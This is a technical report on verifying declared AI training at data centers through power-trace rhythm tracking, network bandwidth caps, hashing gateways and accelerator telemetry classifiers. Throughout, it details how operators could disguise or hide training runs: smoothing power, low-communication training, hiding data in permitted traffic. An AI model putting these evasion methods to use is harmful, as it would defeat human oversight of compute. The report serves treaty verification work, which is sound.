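Software can separate a power trace into frequencies, measured in hertz (Hz), or cycles per second. A steady rhythm appears as a narrow peak, which engineers call a line. The line moves when a training run slows down because a chip overheats or a network link becomes congested. These slowdowns can reach tens of percent and last for hours. A test for a line at one fixed frequency detected 98% of simulated runs when the frequency was steady, but only 59% when it typically drifted by 0.1 Hz.

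Kimpson and colleagues therefore follow the line as it moves, with a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research. Their software divides a five-minute trace into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds. In each frame, it measures the strength of the fluctuations in 23 narrow frequency bands between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz, and gives each band a contrast score:

L = ln(strength in this band ÷ median strength of all the bands)

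A typical band has an L of 0, and a band twenty times as strong has an L of 3.0. The software then picks one band from each frame to form a path, and scores the path as follows:

V = (sum of L along the path − total number of bands moved) ÷ number of frames

The detection statistic is the highest V that any path reaches. Each move from one band to the next subtracts one point, so the path follows a line only if the line is strong enough, for long enough, to add more points than the moves subtract. Suppose a line twenty times as strong as the median moves two bands away for a single frame and then returns. Following it subtracts 4 points, 2 in each direction, and adds only 3.0, so the best path stays where it is. If the line stays away for two frames, following it adds 6.0 points, which outweighs the 4 subtracted.

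There are about 10^49 possible paths. The Viterbi algorithm, a standard method for such problems, finds the best one without trying them all.

Even pure noise has a best path, so the verifier needs a threshold. In one example of simulated inference, the best path scores 0.73, because the strong fluctuations do not stay near any one frequency for long. The threshold is about 0.91, which 1% of the simulated honest traces exceed. At that false-alarm rate, the tracker caught every undisguised training run with moderate drift and 96% of those with the largest drift. An idealized test given the exact frequency pattern of both kinds of work caught all of them, so a better detector could improve on the tracker by at most four percentage points.

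### Disguised runs and a full day of readings

Kimpson and colleagues also simulated eight ways of disguising the rhythm. Seven hid at most 24% of the five-minute traces. The eighth hid up to 73% without slowing the accelerators, but it made the model learn less efficiently. Small models trained with this disguise on a real A100 needed 93% more computation to reach the same result, or 81% more after careful tuning. Another version of the disguise hid 55% of the traces and required 267% more computation. The models had only 30 million parameters, so how much more computation a large model would need remains unknown.

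A large training run lasts for days or months, which gives the verifier many chances to catch it. It also creates many chances for a false alarm. A day contains 288 five-minute traces, so a 1% rate would produce about three false alarms a day at an honest facility. The team therefore combines the traces into one test. For each trace, the software estimates p, the share of honest traces that score at least as high, and converts it into a factor:

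factor = 1 ÷ (2 × √p)

A p of 0.5 gives a factor of 0.71, and a p of 0.01 gives a factor of 5. The software multiplies the factors as the day goes on and raises an alarm when the product exceeds 1,000. Four traces in a row with a p of 0.01 bring the product to 625, and a fifth brings it to 3,125. At an honest facility, the chance that the product ever exceeds 1,000 is at most 0.1%, no matter how long the verifier watches. This guarantee assumes that the traces are independent, which might not be true at a real facility where the same background jobs run for weeks.

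At this false-alarm rate, the test caught 44% of runs with the most effective disguise within an hour and 87% within a day. It caught every run with the other version within six hours. In 25 of the 200 runs with the most effective disguise, the evidence did not build up, so the test would probably never have caught them.

An alarm on the first day would be useful because it would come before a run of 10^24 operations had finished, which takes the example facility 42 hours at its declared rate. However, an operator could spread the run over a month by using a small part of the facility. The run would then take up only about 6% of the facility's declared work, whereas the largest job in the simulations always accounts for at least 20% of peak AI power.

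### The minimum meter and ordinary billing intervals

In the simulations, a modest meter was enough, provided it took at least two readings a second and averaged the power over no more than half a second for each. With one reading a second, the tracker detected only 33% of undisguised runs. If the rhythm also repeats once a second, every reading falls at the same point in the cycle, so the readings barely change. Averaging over a full second reduced detection to 32%, because each reading then includes both the high and low parts of a cycle.

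Two readings a second are enough only if the meter has no anti-alias filter, which removes variations too fast for the meter's sampling rate. A meter with a sharp filter would need about 3.4 readings a second to cover the whole range of training rhythms.

The meter does not have to be especially accurate. The simulated meter had random noise of about 0.5% of its average reading, much less than the workloads' own fluctuations. At two bytes per reading, a day of data would take up about 350 kilobytes.

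A Texas revenue meter records every 15 minutes, an interval 1,800 times as long as the half second required here, so each billing reading averages over about 900 training cycles. Operators and utilities take faster readings for other purposes, but these are still too slow. Ardestani and colleagues report that Meta's system reads its most critical electrical equipment every three seconds at best. Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) report in *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* that grid operators receive substation readings about once a second.

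| Readings | Interval | Simulated detection of undisguised training |
|---|---|---|
| Utility billing | 15 minutes | No better than chance |
| Meta's site monitoring | 3 seconds at best | No better than chance |
| Grid operator's substation readings | 1 second | 33% |
| Verifier's minimum meter | 0.5 seconds | Nearly 100% |

The simulations stop at one reading every two seconds. The tracker already did no better than chance at that rate, so the first two rows follow from that result.

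One-second readings may still help detect training that spans several sites. Chaudhary and colleagues simulated a grid with three AI data centers and looked for slower swings, lasting 10 to 30 seconds, that appeared at several substations together. Their index is the share of the variation that the substations have in common. For three substations, it ranges from one-third when they vary independently to one when they move in perfect step. A verifier could infer from a high value that separate sites were working on the same job, but not what the job was.

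### Honest loads that look like training

A line in the power trace shows that something behind the meter repeats about once a second, but training is only one possible cause. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads that train no model, including a non-AI program that repeats a similar cycle, an inference server that receives requests at regular intervals, and a power controller that switches back and forth. They tested three classifiers that use several features of the trace, and each labeled all five loads as training at least 97% of the time.

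Some of these cycles occur in real equipment. On a single A100, the team measured a line at 0.31 to 0.45 Hz that came from the card's power management. The controllers on thousands of cards would not stay in step, so at a large facility this line should be much weaker relative to the training signal. Inference can also be regular, for example when a group of servers only reads prompts or when an operator processes a large batch of documents overnight.

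Gravitational-wave researchers keep lists of the spectral lines their own instruments produce and discard any signal that matches one. A verifier could make a similar list for each facility but would need access to the hardware, and an operator who knew the list could exploit it.

Better software cannot remove the ambiguity completely. One of the five simulated loads does all the work of training and then discards the result. Its power trace is the same as that of real training, so no method that uses only the trace can tell the two apart. The single-chip monitor in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* also flagged a run that discarded its results, and its alarm was on 99.8% of the time when the card did undeclared work unrelated to AI. Kimpson suggests treating an alarm as the IAEA treats an anomaly, as a reason to investigate rather than proof of a violation.

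At facilities permitted to do some training, the tracker would detect the permitted runs as well. The verifier could not tell from the tracker which run a line belongs to or how many operations the run involves. For that, the verifier would have to return to the energy account, which has wide margins.

Training can also resemble inference in a power trace. A hall that only generated output for reinforcement learning might have a trace like that of an ordinary inference hall, but none of the three studies covers reinforcement learning.

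### Energy storage between the meter and the accelerators

A battery can remove the rhythm before it reaches the meter by discharging while the accelerators calculate and recharging while they wait, so the feed supplies steady power. With a 3.4 MW swing and a one-second cycle, 70% of which is spent calculating, the example facility would have to store only about 0.2 kWh per cycle, roughly what four laptop batteries hold. But the equipment would have to absorb power at 2.4 MW and repeat the cycle 86,400 times a day. *Phase-Coordinated Model Predictive Control for AI Training Power Smoothing* (2026) notes that such storage adds to investment costs and that repeated charging and discharging can wear out batteries faster.

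Operators have good reasons to smooth their power draw. A load that swings at a steady rate can set off growing oscillations in the grid, and *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) reports that the North American Electric Reliability Corporation has raised this concern about AI. *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026) describes guidance that points toward connection rules to limit the size of the swings. A verifier therefore cannot treat a smooth power trace as a sign of cheating.

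Kimpson and colleagues did not simulate storage large enough to flatten the load. They propose adding a second meter between the storage and the accelerators, where the rhythm remains. A meter on the storage itself would also work, because the battery must charge and discharge in time with the training run. If the batteries serve a whole site or a row of racks, either option needs only a few more meters.

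Storage inside the racks is harder to deal with. *EasyRider* proposes a rack power supply that spreads sudden changes in power draw over thirty seconds or more, so even a meter on the rack's input would record only a gradual change. To record the sudden changes at the example facility, the verifier would have to measure inside 512 racks, between each rack's storage and its servers.

Software can also smooth the load, and moving the meter does not help then, because the accelerators themselves draw steadier power. At Meta, Ardestani and colleagues used such software to protect the grid and report that it completely removed the training pulses while slowing the work by less than 3%, far less overhead than the disguises in the other studies. Kimpson and colleagues simulated similar smoothing, and their tracker still detected every run, so a weaker rhythm may remain after the large pulses are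 gone. Meta's site monitoring takes readings at least three seconds apart, which is too slow to show whether such a rhythm remained there. The smoothing also uses extra energy, which the verifier would have to allow for when comparing the meter reading with the declared work.

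## Network links between halls and to the outside

Smoothing the power draw can weaken a training run's rhythm at the power meter, but the accelerators still have to exchange corrections to the model's weights over network links, which a verifier can meter separately. The verifier could meter the links among accelerators, between halls or to the outside world, using a byte counter, a flow record or a full tap at each.

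A byte counter adds up the data crossing a link in each direction. A flow record also lists which machines communicated, when each exchange started and stopped, and how much each machine sent. Switches and routers can usually produce both, but the operator controls that equipment. A full tap copies the traffic itself, for example with a passive splitter that diverts part of the light in an optical fiber. If the operator encrypts the link, the copy is unreadable without the keys, although the traffic's volume and timing remain visible.

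| Links | What crosses them | Rate at the example facility | Byte counter | Flow record | Full tap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Among accelerators | Corrections, intermediate results, parts of the model | Up to 400 Gb/s per accelerator across a hall | How heavily the links are used | Which accelerators work together | Numbers used in the calculation |
| Between halls | Corrections, checkpoints, copies of models | About 800 Gb/s each way for one conventional training run | Whether there is enough traffic for conventional training | Whether the halls exchange similar amounts at regular intervals | The corrections or files, if unencrypted |
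| To the outside | Prompts, answers, training data, copies of models | About 1.6 Gb/s for a busy text service | Total data in and out | Network addresses of senders and recipients | The prompts and answers, if unencrypted |

Traffic among accelerators is the hardest to interpret from volume alone. Inference on large models needs fast links, as training does, because one copy of the model may occupy many accelerators. Training and inference are much easier to tell apart from the traffic between halls.

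### Training traffic and serving traffic

Suppose the operator divides the example facility into two halls of 8,192 accelerators and trains a trillion-parameter model across both. Each hall processes half of every batch, sends its corrections to the other hall and receives the other hall's corrections. At two bytes per parameter and 20 seconds per step, the traffic is:

data per step = 10^12 × 2 bytes = 2 TB each way

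average rate = 2 TB × 8 bits per byte ÷ 20 seconds = 0.8 Tb/s each way

At its declared rate, the facility could process about 22 million tokens in 20 seconds. This is a realistic batch size, since Meta used 16 million tokens per step for Llama 3.1 405B. The link may have to be faster than the average rate if the halls stop computing during the exchange. Completing the exchange in two seconds would take 8 Tb/s.

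Suppose the facility serves the same model to customers and generates a million tokens a second. A chat service often sends each token in its own message of about 200 bytes, most of which is labels and formatting, so the outgoing traffic is 200 MB/s, or 1.6 Gb/s. Over a day, the training run sends 8.6 PB each way between the halls and the text service sends 17 TB to its users, a difference that a byte counter could easily detect.

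The 500-fold difference depends on the service. A smaller model produces more tokens on the same hardware, and at 2,000 tokens a second per accelerator, the facility would send out 52 Gb/s and the ratio would fall to 15. But a token needs only about 17 bits without its packaging, which would reduce the original 1.6 Gb/s to 17 Mb/s.

Scher and Thiergart calculate a much larger ratio, about 1.5 million to one, for groups of 128 H100s. They estimate that each group would have to send 131 GB of corrections a second when training Llama 3.1, but only 85 KB of tokens a second when doing inference. The ratio is larger partly because they count tokens without packaging and partly because the groups are smaller. A group of 128 accelerators handles far fewer tokens than a hall of 8,192, but it has to send as many corrections per exchange because the amount depends on the size of the model.

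### Training with fewer exchanges

These figures assume that the halls exchange corrections at every step. DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), a method published in 2023, lets distant sites train one model with far fewer exchanges. Each site starts with the same parameters, trains its own copy for a set number of steps, H, and then calculates how much its parameters have changed. The sites average these changes, apply the average to the starting parameters, and begin the next round from the result.

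DiLoCo reduces total traffic by roughly a factor of H, but *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) identifies a loss of quality when the separate changes are combined. In early tests that Scher and Thiergart review, a model with 150 million parameters performed about as well with 500 steps between exchanges as with conventional training. A model with 1.1 billion parameters did slightly worse than with conventional training at 125 steps, and worse still at 500.

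The original method still sends the whole model's changes at once, so it needs a fast link for a short time. Later versions divide the model into fragments and send each fragment's changes in turn while training continues. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) uses 24 fragments and exchanges one at each step, so each fragment crosses the link once every 24 steps. The paper also simulates sending each change as a 4-bit number instead of a 16-bit one. The table gives the simulated bandwidth, in Gb/s, needed to train a 5-billion-parameter model while spending 90% of the time on calculation.

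| Method | 2 sites, 1-second steps | 2 sites, 5-second steps | 8 sites, 1-second steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional training | 104 | 21 | 183 |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 16-bit | 1.7 | 0.34 | 3.0 |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 4-bit | 0.43 | 0.08 | 0.75 |

The 4-bit version needs about 240 times less bandwidth than conventional training. The team also trained real models with the method, but the main comparisons did not use the 4-bit exchange. A 9-billion-parameter model scored 0.2 points higher than its conventionally trained counterpart on text tests and 0.9 points lower on image tests.

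In a separate experiment, the team trained a 12-billion-parameter model on eight groups of chips spread across the United States. Training ran at about the same speed as with all the chips in one data center, while conventional training over the same links was more than ten times slower. Google DeepMind's announcement of the work, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), gives the bandwidth as 2 to 5 Gb/s. The paper calls the speed comparison somewhat contrived, because a company planning a large conventional run would reserve more bandwidth.

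Other groups are trying to reduce the time that sites spend waiting for each other. Kopyshevskiy, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *LACCO*, let each exchange take as long as a whole round of local training. They tested this on models of up to 0.5 billion parameters, with up to 16 copies. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) lets the copies differ slightly instead of making them identical after every round, and reports better tolerance of communication failures. Both approaches could spread an exchange over a longer period, leaving fewer bursts for a byte counter to detect.

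Applied to the trillion-parameter example, these savings nearly close the gap between training and serving:

| Exchange between the two halls | Average rate each way | Compared with serving at 1.6 Gb/s |
|---|---|---|
| Every step, 16-bit | 800 Gb/s | 500 times |
| Every 24 steps, 16-bit | 33 Gb/s | 21 times |
| Every 24 steps, 4-bit | 8.3 Gb/s | 5 times |
| Every 100 steps, 4-bit | 2.0 Gb/s | 1.25 times |
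| Every 500 steps, 4-bit | 0.4 Gb/s | One quarter |

The last two rows are speculative because the 12-billion-parameter run was about 80 times smaller than this model, and the longest intervals come from models much smaller than that. But the middle row uses the same interval as the Google experiments, and training at that interval needs only about 1% of the conventional bandwidth.

### What a bandwidth limit would prove

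A verifier could cap the speed of a link instead of only measuring its traffic. If the link between the two halls is capped at 10 Gb/s, a conventional exchange of 2 TB takes 27 minutes, and each 20-second step becomes about 80 times as long. The cap is therefore strong evidence against conventional training across the halls, but weak evidence against low-communication training, which could exchange 4-bit changes every 24 steps and stay below the cap. A cap low enough to prevent exchanges every 100 steps would be close to the traffic of an ordinary text service.

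A cap between halls also has no effect on a training run that fits inside one of them. At the declared rate, 8,192 accelerators would need three and a half days to perform the 10^24 operations that the draft treaty would ban.

Flow records might help identify training runs that span several halls, because training sends similar amounts of data in both directions at regular intervals. But honest operators also move large files on a schedule. Copying a 2 TB checkpoint to another hall every hour averages 4.4 Gb/s, about half the rate of 4-bit exchanges every 24 steps. The checkpoint travels in only one direction, which helps distinguish it from training unless the operator adds traffic in the other direction.

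The two sites may also communicate indirectly. In Decoupled DiLoCo, each site sends its changes to a central program that runs on ordinary processors. If that program ran outside the declared facilities, flow records would show each site communicating with a server that has no accelerators. A verifier who looked only for links between AI data centers would miss the connection.

Operators also use links between halls for permitted training, so heavy traffic on them does not prove a violation. According to *multicluster training*, a page on Glenn K. Lockwood's website, Google has trained a model across several data centers, with a full copy of the model in each large group of accelerators. A verifier would have to compare the traffic at such a site with the declared training runs.

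Scher and Thiergart propose applying the cap to much smaller groups. They would connect the 128 accelerators within each group at full speed but limit the group's outside link to 1 Mb/s in each direction. The example facility would have 128 of these groups. A physical switch would select the slow or fast connection, and inspectors and cameras would check its position. The groups might also need shielding against hidden radio links.

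The proposal bases its limit on two combined savings that existing research suggested were possible: exchanging data 100 times less often and compressing it 100-fold. Even with both, training Llama 3.1 would need 13.1 MB a second per group, about 105 times the proposed limit. The proposal makes no explicit allowance for future methods, but it leaves some room for them because the combined 10,000-fold saving far exceeds the 240-fold saving in the Google simulation.

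They also considered an operator that divides a model's layers among the groups, with each group passing its intermediate results to the next. With 128 groups and the 1 Mb/s limit, their example could process only 12.5 tokens a second. A 100-fold improvement would raise this to 1,250 tokens a second, still about 2,000 times slower than Meta's training run.

The limit would also restrict some honest work. At 17 bits per token, 1 Mb/s carries about 59,000 tokens a second, or 460 per accelerator. This is less than a quarter of the 2,000 assumed in a newer estimate for this generation of chips, although compressing the tokens would help. Images and video would need much more bandwidth. Loading Llama 3.1 into a group's memory over the slow connection would take 75 days, so Scher and Thiergart would allow full speed occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours.

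An operator could use the fast periods to exchange training changes. At the speed of Meta's run, however, 48 hours contain nearly 28,000 steps, while the tests described above went at most 500 steps between exchanges. A more serious weakness is that some training now consists largely of generating text, which needs little communication between groups. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that their limits would not slow text generation.

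### A gateway that fingerprints outside traffic

The network can also be used to record what leaves a site and check it later. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, by Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, describes a gateway for every link between a data center and the outside, including the operator's private lines to its other sites. The gateway relies on hashes, which are short fingerprints calculated from data. Changing the data changes the hash, and nobody can work backward from the hash to the data.

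The gateway would usually sit just inside the point where the data center removes the encryption used on the internet. An outgoing message passes through it as follows:

1. The gateway overwrites technical fields that the sender could otherwise choose freely. Where a field has to be unpredictable, the operator and the verifier each contribute a random number, so neither controls the result.
2. It holds the message briefly and releases it on a fixed schedule, so that the timing carries as little information as possible.
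3. A processor calculates a hash of the message's contents and sends only the hash to the verifier. The message continues to its recipient.
4. A passive splitter gives the operator a copy of everything sent to the verifier. The operator can check that it contains only correct hashes, which protects its trade secrets. Both sides record the time.
5. The operator stores the original data for an agreed period, together with a list of the prompts and answers that each hash covers.
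6. Later, the verifier picks a hash and challenges the operator to produce the data behind it. A secure facility re-runs the declared work and checks whether the result has the same hash.

Incoming traffic goes through a similar process. Neither side has to trust a processor supplied by the other, because the splitters let each side check the other's equipment without being able to interfere with it.

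The verifier does not have to check every record. If a share p of the records is false and the verifier challenges k of them at random, the probability of picking at least one false record is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

With 3,200 challenges, the verifier has a 96% chance of finding misreporting that affects 0.1% of the records. To have the same chance of finding misreporting that affects 0.01%, it would need about 32,000 challenges. The number of challenges needed does not depend on the total number of records, as long as that total is much larger than the sample, so a bigger data center does not need more challenges.

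A hidden run of 10^24 operations equals 5.9% of the example facility's declared work in a month. If the operator concealed it by falsifying 5.9% of the records, 53 random challenges would have a 96% chance of picking at least one false record. This calculation assumes that re-running a false record always exposes it and that the hidden work has left false records to find.

### Storage and cost

Cankaya and colleagues estimate the storage for a data center with 100,000 accelerators, each generating 2,000 tokens a second. At 200 bytes per token, the outgoing traffic is 40 GB a second, or about 1,260 PB a year. Storing a year's traffic on 28 TB hard drives at €500 each would cost about €22.5 million, which they put at less than 1% of the cost of such a data center. The estimate covers only the drives, without spare copies or the computers needed to run them.

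If the gateway calculated a hash for each token, the verifier would have to store 200 PB of hashes a year. For the example facility, the same assumptions give about 206 PB of original data, 33 PB of hashes and €3.7 million for the operator's drives.

These estimates are deliberately high. Sending several tokens in each message or compressing the stored data would reduce them considerably. The gateway could also calculate one hash for a larger group of messages. With 100 messages per hash, the verifier at the larger data center would store 2 PB a year instead of 200 PB, but the secure facility would have to reproduce all 100 messages for each challenge.

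The gateway exists only as a design. Cankaya and colleagues' software simulation handled about 39 Mb/s, while the large data center they describe would need 320 Gb/s. They note that other engineers have built the main components to run at 100 Gb/s or more, and they expect a small demonstration to take a few engineers several months.

### Hidden work that sends nothing out

Cankaya and colleagues state that the main limit of their design is that it does not directly prevent hidden work. It is meant to stop the results of that work from leaving. An operator could answer its customers honestly, record every answer accurately, and so pass every challenge, while using spare capacity to train a model that stays inside the building.

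Cankaya and colleagues argue that checking enough records would leave no time for hidden work. Their argument depends on the balance of chip-hours, which has wide margins.

The gateway would still make a hidden model harder to use. If the operator used it to answer customers, the verifier would get different answers when re-running their requests on the declared model. Sending a trillion-parameter model to another site would add 2 TB of traffic that the operator would have to explain. But the result of some hidden work may be only a few numbers or a yes-or-no answer, and no gateway can reliably block so little information.

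An operator might also hide information in permitted traffic. The gateway removes many opportunities for this, but model answers can vary slightly even in honest use. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, this variation could carry a 1 TB model out of a cluster of 200,000 accelerators in under three days. More exact re-running would reduce the risk. Inspectors would also have to stop people from taking storage drives out of the building and check for network connections that bypass the gateway.

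### Taps inside the halls

A verifier would need taps on the internal network to examine the hidden work itself. Baker and colleagues propose devices that record a random sample of the data passing between racks, servers or individual accelerators. The verifier would then compare these samples with the traffic the declared work should produce.

Sampling is necessary because there is too much data to record in full. If all 16,384 accelerators at the example facility used their full share of the hall network, they would send 819 TB a second. Recording one part in 10,000 would still produce 82 GB a second, about twice the outside traffic of the much larger data center in the gateway estimate. A short, random sample could be enough to catch a training run that lasts for weeks, if the verifier can recognize the run.

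The operator and the verifier would both have to trust the taps. Baker and colleagues suggest that all parties use the same simple, published design. The operator could scan the taps and take some apart to look for hidden functions, and could limit what they transmit. The verifier could put them in enclosures that show tampering and inspect a random selection. Taps between racks or servers might fit existing equipment, but the strongest versions would require new hardware next to the chips.

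A tap between servers would also miss work that stays within one server. Eight accelerators in the same server can exchange data over short direct connections without using the hall network, so a small hidden job might send no data through the tap. A large training run would find this harder to avoid, because its servers have to combine their results.

Baker and colleagues list both the taps and the analysis of the recorded traffic as open research problems. The analysis would have to establish that a cluster ran only the work its operator declared, based on traffic that includes the programs sent to the accelerators.

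## What the accelerators report about themselves

Accelerators already contain sensors and counters that measure their own activity, whereas inspectors would have to install network taps. Operators use these readings, called telemetry, to find faulty chips and wasted time. A verifier could use them to estimate how many operations each chip performed, which power meters and network taps measure only indirectly. The table lists the main readings on an H100.

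| Reading | What it measures | Time that one reading covers |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Watts drawn by the whole module | 25 milliseconds or one second, depending on the setting |
| Energy | Running total in millijoules | All the time since the driver last loaded |
| Clock | Cycles per second | A single moment |
| Temperature | Temperature of the chip | A single moment |
| Memory | Amount in use, and how busy the memory is | A moment for the amount, up to a second for the activity |
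| Link traffic | Data exchanged with the server and with other accelerators | Usually a fraction of a second |
| Tensor activity | Share of clock cycles in which the matrix circuits are busy | The collection interval, up to 30 seconds |

A power reading begins at a small resistor on the circuit board. A monitoring chip measures the voltage across the resistor, which is proportional to the current flowing through it. The accelerator's built-in software, called firmware, converts this measurement to watts. The server's operating system controls the accelerator through a driver, which passes the figure to NVIDIA's management library, NVML. Monitoring programs collect the figure from NVML, often for a central database.

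The operator controls everything after the firmware. As Gargiulo and Kulp point out, the operator could invent readings or replay old ones from permitted work while the chip does something else.

### The accuracy of built-in power sensors

NVIDIA used to state in its documentation that power readings were accurate to within 5 watts. Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, tested this claim in a study of more than 70 NVIDIA chips from 12 generations. They could place a separate meter between the power supply and the card for about 20 of the chips. The error grew with the power and was usually within 5%, or 35 watts at 700 watts. A percentage error makes sense because a resistor's true value can differ slightly from its nominal one. NVIDIA documentation cited by Vercellino and colleagues also gives 5%.

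Each card's readings rose almost exactly in line with its true power, so a verifier could test a card once against a better meter and correct its later readings.

The example facility's accelerators draw at most 11.5 MW, so if every chip's reading were off by 5% in the same direction, the total error would be 573 kW. Independent errors would nearly cancel, leaving about 4.5 kW (35 watts per chip times the square root of 16,384 chips). Yang and colleagues found no pattern in the errors by model or manufacturer, which suggests that much of the error would cancel, but they could test only a few cards of each kind.

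The sensors on the A100, and on the H100 in its "instant" setting, also measure power for only 25 of every 100 milliseconds. When the team ran a load that switched on and off, the A100's energy estimates varied by up to 30% between trials. Across nine ordinary programs on two types of card, the average energy error was 39% after a single run. Repeating each program, varying its timing and correcting for the sensor's delays reduced the error to about 5%.

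A verifier could not ask an operator to repeat a month's work, but a month contains about 26 million of these readings per chip. The gaps should matter much less over a month, unless the work repeats in step with the sensor.

To measure the energy of short tasks, researchers often use the running energy total instead of power readings. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) uses it because power averaged over one second cannot resolve brief bursts. The labels on power readings can also be misleading. On NVIDIA's GH200, which combines an accelerator with an ordinary processor, Yang and colleagues found that the "instant" power figure included both, while the "average" figure covered only the accelerator.

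### Estimating operations from busy time

AI programs perform nearly all their arithmetic in tensor cores, circuits designed to multiply matrices. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, by a team at NVIDIA, estimates operations from the share of cycles in which these circuits are busy and the chip's clock speed:

operations per second = processing blocks × operations per block per cycle × clock speed × busy share

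Suppose an H100's tensor cores are busy half the time, and the clock averages 1.464 billion cycles a second instead of its maximum of 1.83 billion. For 16-bit work, the estimate is:

132 × 4,096 × 1.464 × 10^9 × 0.50 = 4.0 × 10^14 operations per second

This is 40% of the chip's peak, the rate the example facility declares, and comes to 1.4 × 10^18 operations in an hour. But the tensor counter does not identify the number format. If the work used 8-bit numbers, the same readings would mean twice as many operations.

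The team tested the method on 3,500 matrix multiplications of known size. For 16-bit work on the H100, the estimate differed from the true rate by an average of 1.9 percentage points of the chip's capacity. Most of the error came from padding. The software divides matrices into tiles of fixed size and fills any incomplete tile with zeros, which the chip also multiplies. Correcting for the padding reduced the error to 0.06 points.

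The demonstrated gap in the energy account was 41 points of capacity, and even its most favorable bound was 5.9 points. At 40% utilization, detecting 10^24 hidden operations in a month at the example facility requires a standard deviation of about 0.64 points. Only the corrected estimate would be accurate enough, at least in these controlled tests. The correction requires the verifier to know the size of the matrices, and the whole method requires correct counter readings.

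The team compared the counters with the utilization figures reported by 608 real training jobs, which ran on 8 to 5,888 H100s. The two differed by 6.2 percentage points on average, partly because the jobs' own figures were wrong. One job on 288 accelerators reported 54% utilization, while the counters gave 26%. Its software used matrix sizes that were too large for part of the model, so it counted about three times too many operations. The corrected figure was 18%.

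Another job's software reported 26% when the counters showed 34%, because it had not counted the intermediate results that the chips calculated twice. Counting them raised the job's figure to 33%. Tensor counters could therefore help an honest operator explain why its chips did about a third more work than it declared. They also cover work that has no declaration. When NVIDIA reviewed a group of its own clusters, it found utilization reports for only about 20% of the work.

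The tensor counter leaves out operations performed by an accelerator's general-purpose arithmetic circuits. On an H100, these circuits can perform only 256 operations per block per cycle, so ordinary AI programs do little of their arithmetic there. But if every H100 at the example facility used them at full speed for a month, they would perform about 2.8 × 10^24 operations. A verifier would therefore also have to read the separate counters for these circuits.

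### Why "GPU utilization" overstates work

The GPU utilization figure on many monitoring screens is usually the share of time in which the chip is running any program, not the share of its capacity in use. A program that kept only one of an H100's 132 processing blocks busy could register as 100%.

In *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power*, Enskat and Wiesner (2026) compared reported utilization with the share of peak arithmetic rate achieved in almost 3,000 training runs on six types of chip. When the chips processed one piece of text at a time, they reached about 1% of their peak rate or less because they spent most of the time moving data, but NVIDIA's utilization figure was 40 to 55%. A verifier who treated that figure as a share of capacity would overestimate the work at least 40-fold. On AMD's MI210, the equivalent figure stayed at 100% in every training run, whatever the amount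 of work.

Power is also a poor substitute for counting operations at such low rates. Most of the chips did far less arithmetic than when processing 128 pieces of text together, but still drew about half to two-thirds as much power.

### Detecting training from nine ordinary counters

Telemetry can also indicate what kind of work a chip is doing. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) trained a classifier to distinguish ML training from other workloads, using only readings that NVIDIA's chips provide without slowing down. Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which published the draft treaty, and Tajdari is at the University of Virginia.

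They read nine counters once a second: chip utilization, memory activity, memory in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and traffic in each direction between the accelerator and its server. The data come from 1,404 runs on nine types of NVIDIA chip, from a laptop graphics processor to the B200, with up to eight chips in one server. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference, and 185 were other work, such as scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining and video processing. In 421 of the training runs, the program was written to disguise what it was doing.

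The software cut the readings into overlapping windows and calculated 166 features for each, such as average power and how regularly it rises and falls. Changes over time matter because averages alone can't always distinguish inference from training. In a separate test on an H100, 101 of 286 inference configurations had a ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic within the range for training. The classifier is a random forest, like Gargiulo and Kulp's. Rahman and Tajdari tried windows from 5 seconds to 2 minutes and used 30 seconds for their main results, although 5-second windows were almost as accurate.

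| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| New runs, all chips and kinds of work together | 98.2% correct |
| Unfamiliar disguises, average of 18 families | 95.2% detected |
| Unfamiliar disguises, including two designed with knowledge of an earlier classifier | 92.2% detected |
| Hardest unfamiliar disguise | 42.6% detected |

The 98.2% is the accuracy on runs held back from training, but the classifier had usually been trained on other runs of the same workload. Gargiulo and Kulp describe it as the average for unfamiliar disguises, but that average is 95.2% or 92.2%. Rahman and Tajdari measured those averages by grouping the disguises into 20 families, training the classifier on all but one family and testing it on the one left out.

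The researchers developed the disguises over five rounds, improving the classifier after each. The disguises included changing how busy the chip looked, using less memory, imitating or mixing in other work, and spreading training across several chips. A classifier trained only on ordinary work missed many of these, including one that it missed every time. Once it had seen examples of a disguise, it detected that disguise 100% of the time.

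In the last round, the evader could study the previous classifier. In the hardest case, the evader hid small amounts of training among much other work, and the improved classifier missed it more often than not. Rahman and Tajdari argue that such methods would waste too much computing time to be practical for the largest training runs. They also argue that training on a given text takes about three times as much energy as inference on it, and that no disguise can remove this difference. The ratio does constrain evaders, but a verifier who does not know how much text a chip processed cannot apply it directly.

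Training spread over several chips was easier to detect, at 99.6 to 100% even when the disguise was unfamiliar. The paper attributes this partly to distinctive traffic on the direct connections between accelerators. None of the nine counters measures that traffic, though, so the classifier must have relied on indirect effects. All the tests ran within single servers, and the largest model trained had 70 billion parameters.

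The classifier mislabeled 3.06% of the windows from other workloads as training, so a verifier would need repeated evidence before raising an alarm, as with the current probes. The tests also did not include inference services that answer many users at once, which would be the main work of many declared facilities.

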